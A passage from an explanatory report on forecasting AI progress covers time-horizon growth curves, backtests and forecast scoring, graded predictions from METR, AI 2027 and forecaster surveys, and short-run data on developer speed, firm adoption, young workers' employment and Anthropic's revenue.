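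Past data offer some support for faster-than-exponential growth. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The power-law exponent in the reanalysis also favored faster-than-exponential growth. But a single change of pace in 2024 would produce both results, and a smooth curve fitted across it would project further acceleration even if the pace has been constant since. Alternatively, AI may be speeding up the research that produces better AI, in which case the acceleration would continue for as long as that feedback did.

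The forecasting group AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, includes this possibility in its model as a single number, the doubling difficulty growth factor, d. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as much progress as the one before, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Growth is exponential when d is 1, faster when it is smaller and slower when it is larger. If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate and the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

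T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

months, or simply nT when d is 1. The table starts from a time horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling of four months:

| d | Growth in the first year | Time to one working year (7 doublings) | Time to about 130 working years (14 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13-fold | 18 months | 24 months |
| 0.92 | 10-fold | 22 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 8-fold | 28 months | 56 months |
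| 1.08 | 7-fold | 36 months | 97 months |

If each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as long as the one before, and d is below 1, the total time stays finite however many doublings there are. The time horizon becomes infinite after 27 months if d is 0.85 and after 50 months if it is 0.92. The two curves look alike over a year of data, but the dates they forecast for the longest tasks are years apart.

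The full model is just as sensitive. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. According to METR's researcher, changing d alone can move this milestone from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on what d should be.

Forecasts also depend on the estimated current pace. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. His median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

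By August the group wanted to depend less on the shape of the curve. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth could lead to vastly different predictions, and that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. They added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that it would be 20 with an Automated Coder, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

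The new method's target is only about four doublings away, so its forecast depends less on the shape of the curve. However, its inputs are less objective, since they rest partly on staff surveys and the forecasters' own judgment. The three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters still disagreed, with overall medians for the Automated Coder of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

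Faster-than-exponential forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. In August 2025 tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave GPT-5's 80% time horizon as 25 minutes. A reader doubted the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which he said would reach four hours by the end of that year. He was right to doubt it, since METR's figure for Opus 4.5, which came out in November, was 42 minutes, two and a half doublings below the curve. A year later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

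Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the steep curves also overpredict progress on real work. He writes that the length of tasks AI handles inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The comparison is useful because it concerns work that people wanted done. But it covers only a few months, and a slope estimated over so short a period is as uncertain for OpenAI's internal data as it is for METR's.

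### Where the shapes agree

How much this disagreement matters depends on the lead time. The next table starts every curve at four hours in December 2025, roughly the linear curve's value in the reanalysis. The power law and quadratic curves run smoothly from that point through the dates in the reanalysis. The two logistic curves have the same early growth as the exponential, with ceilings chosen for illustration.

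| Shape | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 20 hours | 5.7 h | 7.9 h | 13 h | 18 h |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 hours | 6.3 h | 9.8 h | 22 h | 65 h |
| Exponential | 6.4 h | 10 h | 27 h | 180 h |
| Power law | 7.1 h | 13 h | 44 h | 600 h |
| Quadratic | 7.3 h | 14 h | 52 h | 990 h |
| Highest divided by lowest | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 54 |

At three months the curves differ by less than the error in a single measurement, and at six months they are still close. METR's next two record estimates, 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview (added in May), were higher than any of these curves at the time, but their intervals extended down to 5.3 and 8.5 hours, close to the exponential. The gaps could come from noise, a starting point that was too low, or a real acceleration, and two measurements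 aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

At 12 months, the choice of shape matters about as much as the uncertainty in the slope. The exponential and quadratic forecasts differ by a factor of 1.9, which is less than the prediction interval from one year of data (a factor of 4.6 in either direction), but a ceiling of 20 hours would halve the exponential forecast. At 24 months, the shape is the larger source of uncertainty, with forecasts ranging from about two working days to half a working year. A longer record of past scores would narrow that range only if the same shape had held throughout.

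## How forecasts are tested, and how they have done

When several curves fit past data about equally well, forecasters can use a backtest to compare how well each one predicts data it was not fitted to. They pick a cut-off date in the past, fit each curve to the data from before it, forecast what came afterwards and score the forecasts. Then they move the cut-off forward and repeat the process.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* has a series short enough to try this by hand. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, and the post gives time horizons for ten AI models, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. (The human times are estimates for a typical AI researcher working without AI help, so these figures are not comparable with METR's.) The table fits a straight line to the logarithms at four cut-off dates and extends each line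 to February 2026:

| Last model before the cut-off | Models in the fit | Doubling time | Lead time | Forecast for February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 4 | 4.1 months | 17 months | 71 h |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 5 | 4.6 months | 10 months | 45 h |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 6 | 4.8 months | 8 months | 41 h |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 7 | 4.9 months | 6 months | 38 h |

The first forecast is almost twice the measured 37.7 hours because its last point was unusually high. The time horizon of o1-preview was more than three times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only three months earlier, and such a jump strongly affects a line fitted to only four points. The later forecasts are much more accurate, but all four use figures that the post's author calculated in 2026, and someone forecasting in 2024 would have had different figures or none.

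### Scoring a forecast

The usual score is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. With the June 2025 cut-off, the line's forecasts for the next four models were 17, 26, 31 and 41 hours, and the measured values were 14.5, 22.3, 30.6 and 37.7. The RMSE is 0.18 doublings, or a typical miss of about 13%.

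Whether 0.18 is good depends on how hard the forecasting problem was, which is why forecasters compare it with a baseline:

skill = 1 − RMSE of the forecast / RMSE of the baseline

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. A baseline that keeps the time horizon at o3-pro's 11.8 hours has an RMSE of 1.19 doublings, which gives the fitted line a skill of 0.85. But almost any rising line beats that baseline when AI is improving quickly. A more demanding baseline starts from o3-pro's value and adds the average past growth, as in the random walk with drift. Its RMSE is only 0.11 doublings, so the fitted line's skill against it is about −0.6. A claim that a method "has skill" therefore means little unless the forecaster names the baseline.

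Intervals need a separate check called coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Checking it takes many forecasts. If a forecaster's 90% intervals are right, all ten outcomes in a set of ten forecasts will fall inside them 35% of the time. If the intervals are too narrow and cover only 80% of outcomes, that will still happen 11% of the time, so a perfect record on ten forecasts does little to distinguish the two cases. Coverage also has to be judged together with interval width, since anyone can get full coverage with an interval from one minute to a century.

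### Telling a better method from a lucky one

A method can have the lower RMSE by luck. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for this in 1995. For each forecast, the analyst subtracts one method's squared error from the other's to get a difference, d. If the methods are equally good, d should average zero. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

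Here d̄ is the average of the n differences, h is the lead time in steps, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. The formula includes the covariances because forecasts overlap. Six-month forecasts made in January and February share five months, so a surprise in spring affects the errors of both, and counting them as independent trials would overstate the evidence.

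In small samples this test finds differences that don't exist too often. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction in 1997. They multiplied the statistic by

√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n)

and compared the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a higher threshold than the normal distribution. With 17 monthly forecasts, each six months ahead, the multiplier is 0.68 and the threshold is 2.12. The uncorrected statistic then has to exceed 3.1, where the original test asked for 1.96.

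### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Early backtests of AI progress mostly concerned individual benchmarks. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) predicted scores from training compute. His forecasts for models with ten times as much compute missed the average score on a collection of difficult tasks by about 6 percentage points and the scores on single tasks by about 18. In 2025 Govind Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods, some using compute and others the release date, on 38 models. They then used one of the methods to forecast that the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the start of 2026.

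The April 2026 study by Epoch AI applied backtesting to the question of a change of pace. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics scores and an index built from WeirdML. For the mathematics index, the researchers took results on individual questions from several tests, estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability together, and put the abilities on the same scale as the ECI. They fitted eight curves to each measure, with y as the score and t as time:

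| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether to include the bend |
| Line with a logarithmic term | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

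Each curve needed at least four or five points, so the first cut-off was January 2024 for METR's series, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The researchers then added one observation at a time and refitted every curve (an expanding window). At each cut-off they calculated the RMSE for the next point alone and for all points within three, six, nine and 12 months. They had chosen the six-month RMSE in advance as the main measure, as a compromise between testing forecasts further ahead and having only a short record. Since it includes every point up to six months after the cut-off, the typical lead time is closer to three months.

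They also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of data points could have determined the winner. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day, one by repeating the best score so far and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

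On the three measures other than WeirdML, the reasoning split predicted best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher than the line for other models and rose two to three times as steeply. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study is much better evidence against a single straight line than for any particular replacement. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. That agrees with the time horizons in the worked example, where *WeirdML Time Horizons* calls the fit of a single curve remarkably good.

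The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both fields, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

This evidence is limited because the tests cover few separate periods. The ECI test data run for 22 months, from June 2024 to April 2026, which is only long enough for three separate six-month periods. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all three a quarter of the time. Making a six-month forecast every month would produce 17 overlapping forecasts, as in the Diebold–Mariano example, where the threshold is 3.1. METR's series is long enough for four separate periods, mathematics for three and WeirdML for two. Combining the measures doesn't help much, because they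 cover many of the same models and events, and WeirdML is one of the benchmarks in the ECI.

Epoch AI removed each observation in turn, or each block of 10% of the daily data, and recalculated the scores, rather than running a formal test. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. This shows whether the ranking depends on one unusual model, but not whether it would survive another change of pace, because the data contain only one such change.

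The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, although developers announced at the time which of their models were reasoning models. In June 2024 those models did not exist yet, so a forecaster could not have drawn a separate line for them. By December 2024 only two had set records. Epoch AI now scores o1-mini, released that September, at 136.6 and o1, released in December, at 142.7. A line through these two points rises by 23 points a year and reaches 154 in mid-June 2025. The actual record then was between 147 and 150, so the forecast would have been four to seven points too high, about as far off as a forecast of no progress.

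One more model made a large difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025 and scored at 144.6, the slope falls to 14.5 points a year, nearly the same as Epoch's estimate from September 2026. Extended by six months, the new line gives about 153 for the end of September 2025, when the record was about 150. Assuming no progress would have missed by more than five points. So the split became useful about half a year after the first reasoning models came out, for a forecaster who had already decided to ignore all the older data. (Even that forecaster would have lacked these scores, because Epoch did not publish the index until the autumn of 2025.)

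### METR's forecasts of March 2025

Forecasts published before the outcome are a stricter test than backtests, since nobody can adjust the method afterwards. There are few of them, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, along with the lack of independent checks on influential models.

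METR published its two doubling times, seven months for the long run and perhaps four for 2024, in March 2025, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) repeated them that July. The best model in March was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon that METR put at about 50 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out a little over 11 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from 50 minutes, the time horizon would have reached 2.6 hours by then at the seven-month pace and 6 hours at the four-month pace. METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the forecasts were too low by factors of 4.7 and 2.

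That comparison mixes two task suites, because the 50 minutes came from the original one and the 12 hours from version 1.1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Sonnet 60 minutes on the new suite. The next table starts from there and includes three models from the months in between, so that the result doesn't depend on Opus 4.6 alone:

| Model | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast, seven-month doubling | Forecast, four-month doubling | Measured on version 1.1 |
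|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.7 | 1.2 h | 1.3 h | 2.0 h |
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.7 h | 2.5 h | 3.6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 h | 4.7 h | 5.3 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.4 | 3.1 h | 7.2 h | 12 h |

On one suite, the forecasts for Opus 4.6 were too low by factors of 3.9 and 1.7. Over all four models, the RMSE is 1.3 doublings at the seven-month pace and 0.54 at the four-month pace, compared with 2.4 for assuming no progress. This makes the skill of the two forecasts 0.45 and 0.78. (METR made its March 2026 correction after publishing the first three measurements, so those may be up to a fifth too high.)

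At the seven-month pace, the shortfall grows from 0.8 doublings for o3 to 2.0 for Opus 4.6, as it would if the slope were too low. At the four-month pace, it starts at 0.6 doublings for o3, falls to 0.2 for Opus 4.5 and ends at 0.7. Because this second error does not grow steadily with lead time, it looks more like the result of a starting point that was too low, combined with ordinary noise.

Both of METR's lower estimates for Opus 4.6 (7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, 7 hours 38 minutes after the correction for noise) are close to the faster forecast of 7.2 hours, and neither supports the slower forecast. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the 95% confidence interval that Kwa and colleagues gave for the long-run trend, gives a forecast of only 4.2 hours, which is below the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

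Kwa and colleagues' caution about the faster trend was reasonable given how few models supported it, but later models followed that trend, as *METR Time Horizons* notes. The recent pace's four successes in the table count as only one, though, because the models came out within a year of each other. If progress had slowed in the summer of 2025, the slower forecast would probably have been more accurate for most of them.

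A METR researcher who assumed a still faster pace did better. Commenting on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* in spring 2025, the researcher calculated that if the time horizon kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would reach 16 hours in another 12 months and METR would no longer be able to measure it. METR reached that limit on 8 May 2026, almost 13 months after o3's release, when it added Claude Mythos Preview.

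The same researcher guessed that AI would improve this quickly only on well-defined tasks, because companies can train models on them, and would keep to the seven-month pace on realistic work. Nobody has a comparable record for realistic work, but there is some evidence that the gap is widening. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had underestimated AI on big programming jobs whose results are easy to check. He had expected time horizons on such jobs to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but now thought they were around 20 times as long.

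Cotra's January 2026 forecast is harder to grade. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40 hours. Five weeks later, when METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6, she decided her forecast had been far too conservative and that over 100 hours was more likely. METR's old suite can't be used to tell which figure is more accurate, because both are above its limit.

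Her revision relied partly on a very noisy measurement. If the noise-corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes is right, growth at METR's long-run pace would reach 24 hours at the end of December, matching her original median. But she also had evidence that did not depend on a fitted curve. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and other AI agents had built a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Later ECI results also supported her revision. In January she had forecast a top score of 169 at the end of 2026, and the record had already reached 174 in early November.

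### Surveys and tournaments

The largest set of graded one-year forecasts comes from a survey that the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
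| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast, made about a year ahead, had an RMSE of 12 points, compared with 35 points for a forecast of no change. This gives a skill score of about 0.65. The two largest errors, on Cybench and OSWorld, were both underestimates. Some Cybench forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores, which could draw attention to what their models can do in a cyberattack.

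Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, were too high. The survey's forecast was 88% and Pimpale and colleagues' was 87%. The scenario *AI 2027* was further off, with a forecast of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Scores on this benchmark were already near the top of the scale. The models that Epoch had run had together solved 87% of the problems, but no single model came close to that. An extrapolation can easily overshoot when scores have so little room to rise, which is a reason to forecast an open-ended measure such as the ECI and work out the benchmark score from it.

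The respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the total was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was several months old, which explains part of the error. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. They also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge by.

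These respondents were not typical. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, which suggests that the group did not do well only because it expected fast progress.

Forecasters with a more conventional background did much worse over a longer lead time. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) about AI performance in 2025. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge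 and reading, superforecasters had given the eventual results probabilities of 7% to 20%, and experts 21% to 44%. Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off.

The tournament forecasters were predicting three years ahead, and did so before ChatGPT was released, so the comparison with the 2025 survey is not entirely fair. The respondents in 2025 could see several fast trends and had only to extend them by a year. The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed experts regularly since 2025. Most of its questions concern 2027, 2030 or later, so it will take some time to establish a track record.

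The annual State of AI Report has made 78 predictions since 2018, each for the following 12 months, and has graded 69 of them: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of just under half could be excellent for bold predictions or poor for safe ones, and there is no way to tell which because the predictions came without probabilities. The report says one common mistake was predicting things that did happen, but later than forecast. It counts these as misses, which is the correct rule for anyone who needs to know when something will happen.

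### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with many dated, numerical predictions, and its authors have graded themselves twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that progress on the numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Those predictions looked at most nine months ahead. They were too aggressive, whereas the survey's errors on cybersecurity and revenue were in the opposite direction.

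The single figure covers a wide range of results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points, compared with a predicted 13. For the 80% time horizon on coding tasks, the group reports two figures. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph it originally published, but that graph contained an error, and progress was at 104% of the pace the underlying model should have shown. The 104% figure is useful for judging the model, but the 66% figure is the right one for judging the published forecast, because it is based on the curve readers saw.

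The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 65% figure averages them within each category first. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, mostly because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. The group prefers the lower figure because it considers computing power less informative about the pace of AI progress than other measures. The blog Second Thoughts objects that even the 65% mainly reflects benchmark scores and data center construction. It points out that, by the group's own estimate, the factor by which AI speeds up research made only 17% of the predicted progress. Part of that shortfall came from the group lowering its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting date.

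In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%, but they had also changed the set of predictions. They dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified. Events may be catching up with the scenario, but a comparison over time would need both gradings to use the same list.

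An outside assessment, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), covers 53 predictions and counts 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. It lists four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. It has no category for predictions that have failed. These labels give a rough idea of whether events are going in the expected direction, but they don't measure how far off the predicted dates are.

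During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their median dates for a superhuman AI programmer later, then moved them back again in the first quarter of 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt similarly lowered his probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because he had not seen the unusually fast progress he had thought possible that year. By April 2026 he was expecting faster progress again. Each revision followed a few months of new results and was defensible at the time. But when a forecaster moves a date and then moves it all the way back, one of the two moves must have been away from the right answer.

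## Short trends in data on AI's effects in the world

Most of these forecasts were about test scores. Employers, governments and investors also watch whether work gets faster when people use AI, how many firms adopt it, who finds a job and how much customers pay. These series are harder to interpret than the ECI, though they can look much like it on a chart, because even an exact measurement doesn't show why the number changed.

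AI's effects lag behind its capabilities. A firm may need years to reorganise its work around a new tool, so employment figures for 2025 partly reflect what AI could do in 2023. Statisticians also revise their first estimates. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced that its job count for March of that year was probably 911,000 too high. That was only 0.6% of all jobs, but about half the growth the Bureau had reported for the previous twelve months.

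Seasonal changes are also hard to distinguish from a trend in a short window of data. Students use chatbots less in summer, and graduates start looking for work then, so a trend measured from June to October combines seasonal effects with any change due to AI. A forecaster needs two years of data to see each season twice. Interest rates, tax rules and hiring practices also change while AI spreads through an economy, whereas only the model changes between benchmark runs.

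### How much faster developers work

METR ran a randomized experiment to measure how AI affects software developers' speed. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when it was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which staff at AI companies estimate their own gains.

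METR's result is solid for the developers, tasks and tools it studied. Many readers took it as a finding about AI in general, although METR had warned against this. The result was also soon out of date. From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that AI had shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer).

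Both results are consistent with AI having had no effect. The evidence of a change since the first study is slightly stronger. On a logarithmic scale, the returning developers' result differs from the original by about 2.3 standard errors, and the new developers' result by about 2.1. These differences would be just large enough to detect a change if the studies were comparable, but METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and six of the original developers did not return.

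METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models speed developers up materially, but that its experiment had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to do it without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had withheld tasks. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data show.

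This kind of selection can even reverse the measured trend. Suppose AI shortens half of a developer's tasks by 40% and does nothing for the rest, so the true saving is 20%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI helps with out of the experiment, the measured saving is 13%. A year later, a better model shortens the same tasks by 60%, but the developer now keeps four out of five of them out of the experiment. The true saving has risen to 30%, while the measured saving has fallen to 10%.

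Developers had also started to run several AI agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to define. Someone who supervises two one-hour tasks at once finishes both in an hour, but the times add up to two hours. METR is changing the design and exploring other methods, such as having software analyze the transcripts of coding agents.

### Large firms' use of AI

The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million firms every 12 weeks, contacting a sixth of them every two weeks. Until late 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. In September 2025 Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published a chart showing that the share of firms with more than 250 employees that reported using AI had fallen from about 14% in June to about 12% in late August.

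Commentators took the chart as evidence that big companies were giving up on AI and that the boom in AI shares was a bubble. They were inclined to read it that way because a widely quoted MIT report had just found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots brought no measurable return.

Sløk's chart showed a moving average of six surveys, which covers one full rotation of the firms. Neighbouring points share five of their six surveys, so one odd batch of answers affects six points in a row. This turns random errors into smooth slopes. The points for mid-June and late August are about five surveys apart and share only one. The evidence for a decline was therefore in effect a comparison of two rounds of answers over a single summer, and the points in between added little.

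The dip was still visible in November, when The Economist weighted firms by number of employees and found that the share using AI had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%. The unweighted share, which mostly reflects small firms, had risen from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to just under 10% by August 2025 and stayed close to that level.

The Census Bureau then changed its question, which now asks whether a firm has used AI in any of its business functions. These include work such as marketing and bookkeeping, which many respondents had probably not thought of as producing goods or services. Within weeks, the share of all firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 17%. At the earlier pace of about three percentage points a year, that increase would have taken more than two years. A trend line drawn across the change would have shown a sharp acceleration just months after the supposed decline.

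The new wording is better, but nobody can now follow the summer's decline much further on the old question. The higher level shows that answers depended heavily on what respondents thought the question covered. A gradual change in that understanding could have moved the old series by two points without any firm giving up AI, though the higher level doesn't prove that large firms had kept using AI as much as before.

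### Jobs for young workers

Two research groups studied American employment after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and newspapers often presented their conclusions as opposites. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, with a main sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It examines workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. The first version, from August 2025, found a 13% decline in these workers' employment relative to less exposed occupations. The November 2025 revision, with data through September, found a 16% decline.

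The Budget Lab at Yale used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households, to check whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast. It measured change as the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. In October 2025, the Lab reported no "discernible disruption" in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. The mix had changed by about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT came out. The Lab reached the same conclusion in its updates into early 2026.

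The Stanford and Yale findings can both be right. If the young workers in the Stanford study's most exposed group held 2% of all jobs and 16% of them moved to other occupations, the Yale measure would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, too little to stand out from its ordinary movements. A survey of 60,000 households also includes few 24-year-old programmers. The Yale result is good evidence against a large disruption across the economy, but it provides little evidence about a small group.

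The payroll data can show a decline in a small group, but the cause is harder to establish. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues addressed part of the problem by comparing more and less exposed workers inside the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of high interest rates if they make a company cut hiring across all jobs. It does not remove causes specific to the exposed jobs, such as a company correcting its earlier overhiring of programmers. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computing jobs, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule out others.

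The move from 13% to 16% is weak evidence that the effect is growing. The revision added only two months to almost three years of data, so the two estimates share most of their observations. The household survey's record for the same autumn will stay incomplete because the government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting the October 2025 answers.

The Stanford estimate is more useful than Yale's to a government planning help for young programmers, even though the cause of the change it measures is in doubt. Yale's is more useful if the government is worried about mass unemployment.

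### Anthropic's revenue

Revenue has the advantage of reflecting what customers will pay for AI. Todd called it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew in the first three months of 2026 at a rate that would multiply it by 81 in a year.

Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the quarter, which annualizes to 81-fold growth (3⁴). Raising the quarterly factor to the fourth power also magnifies any error in it. If the true factor was 2.7, the annual factor is 53, and if it was 3.3, the annual factor is 119. The revenue figure is itself annualized, since companies like Anthropic usually report a run rate, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The table extends it at three rates that Todd gives: OpenAI's growth of three to four times a year (here 3.5), Anthropic's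 longer trend of ten times a year, and Anthropic's rate from early 2026.

| Growth per year | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | $32 billion | $110 billion | $390 billion |
| 10-fold | $90 billion | $900 billion | $9 trillion |
| 81-fold | $730 billion | $59 trillion | $4,800 trillion |

The world's annual output is about $120 trillion, and at 81-fold growth Anthropic's revenue would pass it in early 2028. Todd did not expect that rate to last, because Anthropic could not have bought enough computing power to serve so many customers and would raise prices only so far instead. But the longer trend, which rests on several years of data, would also take revenue past world output only about two years later. The lowest rate in the table, 3.5-fold growth, proved too low almost immediately. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced a run rate of more than $30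 billion, close to what that rate would have given for the end of the year.

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) also seemed to be accelerating. By Todd's figures, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold in early 2026. Combined revenue can accelerate without any company growing faster than before. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of it. Todd therefore thought the important question was whether Anthropic could keep its pace once it had no more market share to take from OpenAI.

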